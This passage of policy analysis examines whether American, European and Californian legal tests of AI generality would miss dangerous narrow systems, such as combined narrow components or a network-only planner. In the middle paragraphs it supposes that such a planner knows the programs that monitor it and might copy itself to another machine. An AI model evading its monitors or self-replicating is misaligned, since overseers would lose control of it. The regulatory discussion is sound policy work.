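A generality test correctly excludes Stockfish, but some narrow systems can do serious harm, as Knight Capital's order router did. The router would not have qualified as a general-purpose or frontier model under any test. Financial regulators could still punish the company under trading rules, which apply whether or not a program counts as AI. Generality tests work best alongside such rules for particular uses.

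A developer could also build a dangerous system from narrow parts. One program might find weaknesses in software, another might write messages to employees, and a third might plan the order of the steps. Together they could do much of what a general-purpose agent does. The American definitions and the European test for general-purpose models both apply to individual models, so a regulator who examined each part separately might miss what the whole system could do.

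A single narrow system could also be dangerous if its one subject were computers. A planner that learned only from computer networks and could only run commands on them would, like Stockfish, be unable to write a poem or plan a holiday. But its world model would include the machine it runs on and the programs that monitor it, and it might be able to copy itself to another machine. It would have several of the abilities needed in loss-of-control scenarios without much of the generality that the legal tests require.

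Such a planner might fall outside the American definitions because it hadn't learned from a broad set of data. In Europe, it might produce enough text to pass the simple test, since the Commission counts code as text, but still be excluded as too narrow, like the speech transcriber. A regulator could argue that the planner is general because attacking networks involves many distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines allow that argument but don't specify how many tasks are enough.

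For now, the AI systems best known for hacking are general-purpose models, which these laws can already cover. California's legislature acknowledged, in findings that AGORA reproduces, that models less advanced than those at the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.
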